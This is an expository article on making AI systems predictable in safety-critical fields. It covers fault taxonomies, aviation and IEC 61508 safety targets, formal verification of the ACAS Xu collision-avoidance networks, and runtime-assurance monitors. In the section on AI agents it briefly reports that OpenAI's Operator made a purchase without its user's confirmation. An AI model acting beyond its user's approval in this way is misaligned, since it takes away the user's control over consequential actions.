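# Predictable behaviour and failure modes of AI systems in mission-critical domains

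## Predictability and failure modes in critical systems

A mission-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or the environment, or stop a service that many people depend on. Examples include flight controls, hospital ventilators, power-grid controls and the databases a business runs on. Before anyone relies on such a system, its engineers try to establish how it will behave in the conditions it will meet and what will happen when it goes wrong. In some fields they have become very good at this. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, reports that at the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person who flew every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

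Machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to examples instead of writing rules, is now used in these fields, but it is poorly suited to the methods behind that record. Most attempts to make AI predictable still borrow from those methods and use their vocabulary.

### Faults, failures and hazards

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie et al., 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which people treat as synonyms in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a mistake in a program, and can lie dormant for years. When some input activates the fault, it produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. A failure occurs only if the error reaches the outside and the system stops delivering correct service. For example, the software of a hospital pump might mishandle body weights above 150 kg, which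 is a fault. When the first such patient arrives, the pump's memory holds a wrong dose, which is an error. The pump fails when it delivers that dose. This failure is a new fault in the ward, the larger system that contains the pump.

A failure mode is a describable way in which a system can go wrong, as distinct from any single failure. A pump, for example, can deliver too much, too little or nothing, with or without an alarm. A system can also count as failing while it meets its written specification, if the specification described the job badly.

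A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a car following too closely on a wet road. Hazards can occur without failures, and vice versa. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI, describes the crash of a Tesla Model S in Florida in May 2016. The car was running on Autopilot and did not brake when a tractor-trailer crossed its path, and the driver died. No part had broken, but US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing in this way. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

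Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, in the simplest form by multiplying the two. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a hundred people is the same risk as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing one. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, which differs, for example, between a passenger jet and the same aircraft in military use.

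To keep a hazard from becoming an accident, designers look for a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. A car can park, but an airliner at cruising height has no safe state within reach, so it needs a fallback, such as a second computer or the pilot, to take over when the main system fails. Designers also state the conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. A manufacturer might restrict a driving system to motorways in daylight and good weather. The restriction helps only if a change such as fog is detected, and the National Academies point out that the detector may itself rely on machine-learned vision, which has errors of its own.

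### Three senses of "predictable"

People call a system predictable for at least three reasons. It may be consistent, doing the same thing whenever it gets the same task. An observer may be able to foresee when it will succeed. Or its failures may be bounded, meaning that their probability, severity or reach stays under a known limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws much the same distinctions from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, and adds robustness, which concerns how a system behaves when conditions change.

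A hypothetical painkiller pump that gets one dose in ten wrong shows how these properties come apart:

- **It only repeats itself.** The same readings always produce the same dose, but the readings that lead to a wrong dose follow no pattern anyone can find, and a wrong dose can be of any size.
- **An observer can only foresee its failures.** The pump picks a dose at random whenever the patient's weight is missing from the record. A nurse knows exactly which doses to distrust, though the same case gives a different dose each time and some would kill.
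- **Its failures are only bounded.** Wrong doses come at random and without warning, but the syringe never holds enough of the drug to do serious harm.

Foresight is the hardest of these to define because it depends on who is predicting and with what. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) defines predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate a system's key "validity indicators", measurable outcomes such as correctness or safety. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's performance can be predicted well with a formula that uses only how winding the road is. Two others need a formula that also includes fog, and no simple formula works for another two. A passenger in the first car can therefore avoid roads where it is likely to perform badly, while a passenger in one of the last two knows little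 beyond the average.

To turn this into a number, the authors fix a family of predictors *F* that a given budget of data and computing power allows. A predictor *p* looks at a case *x* and states a probability that the outcome *v* will be good (1) and not bad (0). Unpredictability is the average error of the best predictor in the family. With squared error, one of the scoring rules they permit, it is:

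*Q* = minimum over *p* in *F* of the average of (*p*(*x*) − *v*)²

A *Q* of zero means perfect prediction, which is impossible for some systems. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast of heads is always 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A deterministic system has no such minimum error, so in principle someone with unlimited computing power could forecast it perfectly. In practice, finding that forecast is often infeasible, so even a pump that repeats its behaviour exactly can act in ways nobody predicted.

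A system that always fails also scores zero, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* pairs the measure with performance. It proposes looking for a "validity envelope": the largest set of cases in which the system works well enough and the forecast is accurate enough. This is close to an operational design domain that engineers find by measurement. The measure is less useful for critical systems because rare failures barely affect an average. If a system fails once in a million uses, a forecaster who always predicts success has an average error of one in a million but foresees none of the failures. When failures are rare and grave, engineers therefore still need a bound on failures, even if the average error is low.

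### Numerical safety targets

Engineers in the older fields have put much of their effort into that bound. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, ties the acceptable probability of each failure condition to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
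| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in no more than a hundred ways and divided this allowance equally, which gives one per billion hours for each. The target is therefore a rough budget for a single failure condition, not for the whole aircraft. The FAA has kept it because aircraft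 built under these rules have proved acceptably safe.

The rate of catastrophic failure allowed for aircraft systems is too low to measure in flight tests. Manufacturers calculate it instead, usually by assuming that parts fail independently. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If one cause can disable both parts, the calculation is invalid, and the FAA counts the loss of both as a single failure. With rare exceptions, the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its estimated probability.

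Process plants, railways and makers of industrial machinery use a related scheme, IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. It sets requirements for safety functions, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022). Engineers give each function one of four safety integrity levels, according to how much it must reduce risk. A level 1 function divides the frequency of the harmful event by 10 to 100, and a level 4 function by 10,000 to 100,000. If a machine would otherwise kill someone about once in ten years, a level 1 function that divides the frequency by 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. The standard also expresses the levels as hourly rates of dangerous failure. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the range for level 4 as between one dangerous failure in 100 million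 hours and one in a billion.

Failure rates describe parts that wear out better than they describe design mistakes. A faulty program fails whenever it receives the input that triggers the fault, so its failure rate depends on how often that input arrives. The IEC calls these systematic failures, and they are common. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44% to the specification and another 20% to changes made after the system entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but most of those faults were present before the equipment had time to wear. IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures by prescribing ways of working, such as documented requirements and checks by competent staff.

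Dobbe goes further in doubting probabilities, arguing that a single low probability can cover many dangerous scenarios without describing any of them, so designers do better to assume that the model will fail and build constraints that hold when it does. The FAA applies similar reasoning to single failures.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Before engineers can set a bound on a failure, they have to think of it. Failure mode and effects analysis is a standard way of doing so, working upwards from the parts. In outline, the analysts:

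1. List the components of the system, or its functions.
2. Write down every foreseeable failure mode of each. An airspeed sensor can go silent, freeze at its last value or read too high.
3. Trace the effect of each mode on the system and then on the whole aircraft. A silent sensor may set off a warning, while a frozen one goes on supplying plausible numbers.
4. Record how anyone would notice. A failure that nobody notices can wait for a second one to make it dangerous.
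5. Compare severity and estimated probability with the target, and change the design where it misses.

The method is already hard to apply to modern electronics. The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively analyse a microcircuit part by part, so analysts work with functions and compensate with conservative assumptions, for instance that every failure mode has the effect they are concerned about. The analysis still depends entirely on the list in step 2.

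### Why learned systems strain these methods

A programmer who writes braking software starts from a requirement and can point to the lines of code that meet it, but a neural network, the most prominent kind of learned system, has no such lines. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's answers on a set of examples are mostly right, and the National Academies note that the examples then serve as the specification. Nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixels, what makes an image contain a car. When aircraft systems grew too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA turned to checking that the requirements were complete and that the design met them, which can't be done without written requirements.

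Testing cannot cover every possible input to a neural network, because there are too many. A greyscale image of ten by ten pixels with 256 shades has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions, and a self-driving car combines far larger images with laser measurements. Testers have to sample the inputs and assume that the network behaves sensibly between the samples, which is sometimes false. Researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could see no difference, and AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, labelled it an ostrich. Another system, built to tell bears from dogs, relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

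Errors like these look senseless to people, which makes them hard to list in advance. An analyst might list "misses an animal in fog" but is less likely to list "reports a bear because it has snowed". The shortcut also stays hidden as long as the test photographs share the pattern of the training photographs. It becomes visible under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from the data on which engineers built or tested it. Medical imaging systems often face such a shift when they move from a university hospital to one that treats mainly veterans or rural patients.

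A National Academies committee compares the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because a misread image does not necessarily cause a system failure, and a car that misreads one video frame gets another a moment later. But consecutive frames look alike, so a network that misreads one is likely to misread the next, and designers cannot multiply the error rates as if the errors were independent. The committee concludes that designers must expect perception errors and build the rest of the system to cope with them, for example by making a car slow down when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead.

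Retraining an AI system also invalidates part of the evidence that it is safe. After any modification to a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. With conventional code, engineers can often limit that assessment to the changed lines and whatever depends on them. Retraining, however, can alter parameters throughout a network and change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Yet the National Academies also hold that a system needs continual retraining if it operates among new kinds of vehicles or diseases.

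Engineers faced a milder version of this problem with programmable controllers. In the 1980s, many doubted that these could replace relays in safety systems, since software faults could stay hidden and updates could add new ones (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). Industry responded with IEC 61508, so early doubts of this sort can be resolved. But the standard relied on written specifications, and a learned system does not have one in the usual sense.

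### AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools such as a web browser or a database. It works in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. A surrounding program gives the model the user's goal, a description of the tools and a record of the results so far. The model generates text that works out a next step, then issues a command. The program executes the command and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops it.

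Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a nightly backup keeps failing. The agent reads the log, infers that the disk is full, lists the largest files and deletes some. If it misread the log, it deleted those files because of that mistake, and no engineer saw the plan beforehand because the agent made it up along the way. Such errors can build up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete fifty independent steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is only illustrative.

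All three kinds of predictability become harder to achieve. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. Predicting the outcome requires anticipating a whole chain of choices, along with the responses of outside tools. Rabanser and colleagues, who propose separate metrics for these properties, cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without its user's confirmation. The harm a mistake can do depends heavily on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read a database may mislead its user, while one that can also write to it may destroy any data that backups cannot restore.

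## Proving what the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks will do

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that testers never try. Researchers have tested many of their methods for verifying neural networks on the same example, a prototype for ACAS Xu, a system meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

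ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable example for proof. The networks are tiny, and their inputs are physical quantities such as speed and distance. They also approximate a table of intended answers, so engineers can check their outputs against it.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories to the aircraft that carries it. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities:

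- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

The designers computed the advice in advance by modelling an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes and scoring each advisory at every point on a seven-dimensional grid of situations. In flight, the system would look up the nearest grid point and pick the advisory with the best score. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). The designers dropped grid points where the scores changed smoothly, but the remaining 120 million points, with five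 scores each, still needed over 2 GB. That was too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive, so the team wanted a version below about 120 MB.

They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. They first minimised the average squared error, as is standard. The network matched the scores well but often changed the advice, because the two best advisories in a situation may have almost the same score. When the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. The team then put a heavier penalty on errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, and the figure rose to 90–94%. In simulations of millions of encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out jumps between grid points.

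To get answers faster, the developers replaced the single network with 45, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, and produces five scores. All 45 networks together need less than 3 MB.

An engineer can in principle check a table entry by entry, but can't do this with a network, which accepts any speed or distance in its range. Developers had tested collision avoidance logic of this kind in 1.5 million simulated encounters, only a sample of those possible. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that the networks would never give certain wrong advisories.

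### Bounds and case splits

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). If the sign of every sum were known, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could find its largest and smallest output. Over a range of inputs, however, a sum may be positive for some inputs and negative for others. Verification programs commonly deal with this in four steps:

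1. State an input range and a condition on the output. For example, whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict".
2. Propagate bounds. Starting from the input range, compute for each neuron, layer by layer, a range that certainly contains its value.
3. If the resulting range for the output meets the condition, stop, because the proof is complete. If it does not, pick a neuron whose sum could have either sign and treat the two possibilities as separate cases, each with tighter bounds.
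4. Repeat until the bounds prove every case or until some input turns out to break the condition. Such an input is a counterexample.

A network with two neurons is enough to show this. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose the property to prove is *y* ≤ 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges puts *y* between 0 and 2, which is not good enough. This estimate is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 at once, and no value of *x* does that. Splitting at *x* = 0 solves the problem:

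- If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0. Then *y* = *x*, which is between 0 and 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0. Then *y* = −*x*, which is also between 0 and 1.

Both cases satisfy *y* ≤ 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the property had been *y* ≤ 0.9, the search would have ended with a counterexample such as *x* = 1.

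Each split can double the number of cases, and 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast. A usable program therefore has to avoid most of the splits. Their program, Reluplex, looks for a counterexample with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It lets neurons break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after five repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often determined the signs of all the others.

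Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits needed. In the example, ReLU(*x*) is never more than (*x* + 1)/2 in the given range, and ReLU(−*x*) is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. These two limits add up to 1, which proves the property without any split. The best current tools propagate linear bounds of this kind and split only when the bounds don't prove the property.

### Results for the 45 networks

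Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and others on only one. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

| Property | Result | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks; time ran out on 4 | 394,517 seconds (4.6 days) for the 41 proofs |
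| 3. If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 28,156 seconds (7.8 hours) |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the advisory is weak left or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 40,102 seconds (11.1 hours) |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real defect, an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

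Proving a property of a single output is now close to a solved problem for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu. Every year since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), using standard problems and rented computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, usually within a few seconds each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The 186 problems include those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Some of the improvement since Reluplex comes from graphics processors.

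### The aircraft in the loop

Property 3 guarantees only that the network orders a turn at one moment. Whether the turn prevents a collision also depends on how fast the aircraft responds and on what the system advises a second later, when it may be using a different network. Engineers call a property of a single output open-loop and a property of the controller and aircraft acting together closed-loop. Three years after Reluplex, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the 45 networks prevent every collision. Researchers already had methods for checking closed-loop properties. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes one that overestimates the set of states the aircraft could reach and checks whether that set includes a near collision, but the paper applies it to open-source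 imitations of the ACAS systems.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted the full proof for the prototype networks. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They took every near collision, meaning that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left, and divided these states into about 1.27 million small groups.
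2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which rules the collision out, or until the trail led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km), where the system is not yet active.

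The search usually found a complete trail within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such trails on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, an intruder was catching up from behind, and the slower aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed from one side of the tail to the other, and the number that encodes it jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused the error.

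They did obtain a proof for a much narrower operational design domain, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). That is faster than an airliner cruises, so the result is of little use for most drones. The proof took 32 minutes and covers only a version of the system that rounds its inputs. When they tested the original networks at 964 feet per second, they again found a collision.

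Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when both aircraft started at the same height and stayed there, but only 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters, when they started at different heights. The system may still prevent far more collisions than it causes. Developers usually judge such systems by the total number of near collisions with and without them, and a system can do well on that measure while steering some aircraft into collisions they would otherwise have avoided. Bak and Tran did not run their search on the original table, so it is unclear how much the compression contributes to the problem.

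They suggest that the rounding step could help with certification, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table again, and engineers can check it by running it on every possible input. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes using binary decision diagrams instead of networks. A binary decision diagram stores a table as a chain of yes-or-no questions and keeps only one copy of any part that repeats. This may be the simpler solution if networks were used only to save memory.

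### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Two computers that add up the same neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different results, which can change the advice near the boundary between two advisories.

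Verification tools also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions were at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Some newer tools handle rounding better. The developers of PyRAT, one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu problem, say that its results allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers of VNN-COMP rewrote their rules on counterexamples for 2026 because of rounding, but they concede that in borderline cases the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network.

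Ordinary programming mistakes are a larger problem in practice. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in one set of image networks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so false claims of proof would rarely be caught. The organisers eventually want every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check.

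### Choosing the properties

Someone also has to specify the properties that a verifier checks. Property 2 in Katz and colleagues' list required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may advise another even though the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant that the property needed correcting.

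A missing property is harder to notice. None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to end up apart, so the proofs by Katz and colleagues can be correct even though Bak and Tran found collisions with the same networks.

Researchers can state properties of the ACAS Xu networks that mean something to a pilot, because the networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds. When the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, researchers mostly prove the weaker property that the network's answer for one picture stays the same when the pixels change slightly.

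### Larger networks and language models

The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Each property concerned small changes to a single image, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. These changes leave the signs of most neurons fixed, which makes the proofs feasible despite the network's size. The proofs don't apply to any other images. In another set of problems, for indoor robots, the task was to determine whether a label stays the same when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

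A network's size is therefore a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it. α,β-CROWN could not solve 5% of 60,000 problems on six much smaller image classifiers, even with 1,000 seconds for each problem and even though the classifiers' makers had trained them to be easy to verify. That kind of training also lowers accuracy. One of the classifiers, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, labelled 57% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label stable for only 35%.

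Language models are built from transformers, which multiply their inputs with one another, and these operations are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformers in the contest's vision set had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of their test images correctly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a larger transformer, the early language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The test checks whether the model's next token, or word fragment, stays the same when the numbers that represent an eight-token text shift very slightly. The method certified 40% of the sampled cases at one size of shift. It relies on a safety multiplier, which the researchers set at 2.0 because tests had contradicted some certificates at 1.5. Because they chose the multiplier from tests, the 40% is a well-tested estimate rather than a strict proof.

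Even a flawless version would fall far short of proving how a language model will behave. Two requests with the same meaning can use entirely different words, so a small numerical range around one request does not cover its rewordings. One set in the contest tries to address this by defining a box that contains several paraphrases of a sentence and checking whether a small classifier classifies every point in the box the same way. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. The proofs did not cover the language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

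A language model's conduct also spans many tokens. An AI agent's commands change the files and web pages it reads next, so verifying the agent is a closed-loop problem far larger than that of two aircraft in an otherwise empty sky. Verification requires a condition that a computer can check, such as "the score for 'clear of conflict' is not the lowest", and nobody has written one for "does not mislead the user".

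### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless believe that proof should become the standard for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, using three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Bak and Tran's analysis has the same structure on a small scale, with the equations of flight as the world model, the 500-foot limit as the specification and the backward search as the verifier.

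The proposal has merit because a sound proof covers rare cases, which tests are likely to miss, as firmly as common ones. It is also flexible. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty, and the world model can be incomplete as long as it is detailed enough for the specification and preferably errs on the side of caution. It may not be necessary to verify a language model either, because a large model could design a small controller and the proof would then be about the controller.

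Proving what a network will do is also taking less effort. Two researchers built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the 2026 contest and received no penalties for wrong answers.

The main objection is that the world model and the specification are harder to get right than the proof, and faster provers do not help with either. The guarantee holds only if the world model is correct, and Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. This is already difficult with two aircraft. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight, but real intruders do not always do so. Safety cannot be proved if the intruder is allowed any manoeuvre, since a faster intruder that tries to collide can succeed whatever the other aircraft does. Someone therefore has to decide which manoeuvres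 are plausible, and that depends on how pilots behave, which cannot be established mathematically. For a hospital or an office, there are no equations to start from, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

The objection is weaker where the physics is well understood and engineers already express safety as numerical limits. The 2026 contest included networks that propose settings for a power grid, with limits on voltages and on the flow through each line. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted 6, although the problems' designers admit that the input changes they tested do not exactly match physical laws. For AI agents, the properties that engineers can state precisely tend to be narrow, such as a rule that no command may delete a production database without approval. Engineers can enforce such a rule with a small program between the agent and the database, and verify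 that program instead of the agent. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to aircraft, with a simple, trusted monitor that can take over from a controller nobody has been able to verify.

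## Backup controllers in fighter aircraft and their limits in air defence

With runtime assurance, engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple backup controller it can switch to, not the complex main controller. The method has worked very well in fighter aircraft, where it has pulled F-16s out of dives that their pilots had stopped controlling. It transfers poorly to air defence because a backup there may have no safe action to take.

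### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in the 1990s and called it Simplex. They wanted to let operators replace control software while the machinery kept running. New software might contain mistakes, so the old program stayed ready to take over. In a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example. Its flight computers run sophisticated control laws and keep in reserve a simpler set derived from the 747's.

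*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies deciding when to switch to the backup as the key challenge of the design. The monitor must switch early enough for the backup to save the system, but not so early that the complex controller hardly gets used.

A monitor must act before the system crosses a limit, while the backup can still prevent it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the system within the rules from then on. The monitor has to keep the system inside the safe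 set. The size of that set depends on the backup, so the driving program can stay in control for longer in a car with better brakes.

### A braking example

Suppose an unverified program drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The monitor checks every half second, and the backup only brakes. In the worst case, the program accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check. The brakes slow the car at 5 m/s².

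1. In half a second of full acceleration, the car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m.
2. Its speed rises to 21 m/s.
3. Braking from that speed takes 21² ÷ (2 × 5) = 44.1 m.

The monitor must therefore take over if the obstacle is less than 54.35 m away. For speed *v*, checking period *T*, worst-case acceleration *a* and braking *b*, the general rule is:

*d* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b*

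If the car starts in the safe set, it never leaves it. Suppose the car can still stop in time at one check. The monitor leaves the program in charge only if it calculates that the car will also be able to stop in time at the next check, whatever the program does. Otherwise the monitor brakes and the car stops. This argument doesn't depend on how the driving program works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can change the complex controller without repeating the safety proof. That is a large advantage with neural networks that need retraining.

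The monitor can be less cautious if it checks the program's command before carrying it out. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a form of the Simplex rule in which the monitor predicts the next state under the requested command, passes the command on if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise sends the backup's command. If the program is already braking gently, at 1 m/s², the monitor can wait until 47.9 m to switch to the backup. Other changes to the assumptions move the switching point much further.

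| Assumption | Distance at which the monitor takes over |
|---|---|
| Original example | 54.35 m |
| Monitor checks every 0.05 s | 41.4 m |
| Monitor sees that the program is braking at 1 m/s² | 47.9 m |
| Sensors may overstate distance by 2 m and understate speed by 0.5 m/s | 58.7 m |
| Wet road, braking at only 3 m/s² | 83.75 m |

Sensor error adds only a few metres to the stopping margin here, provided its limits are known. A wrong assumption about braking is far more dangerous. If the monitor assumes a dry road and the road is wet, the car may begin braking with 44.1 m left when it needs 73.5 m. It would hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h), even though the monitor was working as designed.

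False alarms have a different cause, which is sensor error. A monitor that checks twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour. If its sensors falsely report an obstacle once in a million checks, the car makes a needless emergency stop about every 139 hours, and another car may hit it from behind. Designers can require stronger evidence before the monitor counts something as an obstacle, but it will then miss more real ones. The formula can't guide this choice because it assumes the obstacle is real.

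### Better backups and a standard

Much of the newer research aims to keep the complex controller in charge for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot with several backup controllers and a method for calculating, during operation, which states each backup could recover from. The complex controller may then take the robot into any state from which at least one backup can recover it. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and it also kept a controller trained to imitate examples within safe limits.

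*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't require the backup controller to be verified in advance. The backup proposes a whole sequence of commands that ends in a safe condition, and the monitor checks the sequence before the complex controller may act. If a new sequence fails the check, the system carries out the last one that passed. With this method, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Safety now depends on the monitor's model of how the aircraft fly instead of on a verified backup.

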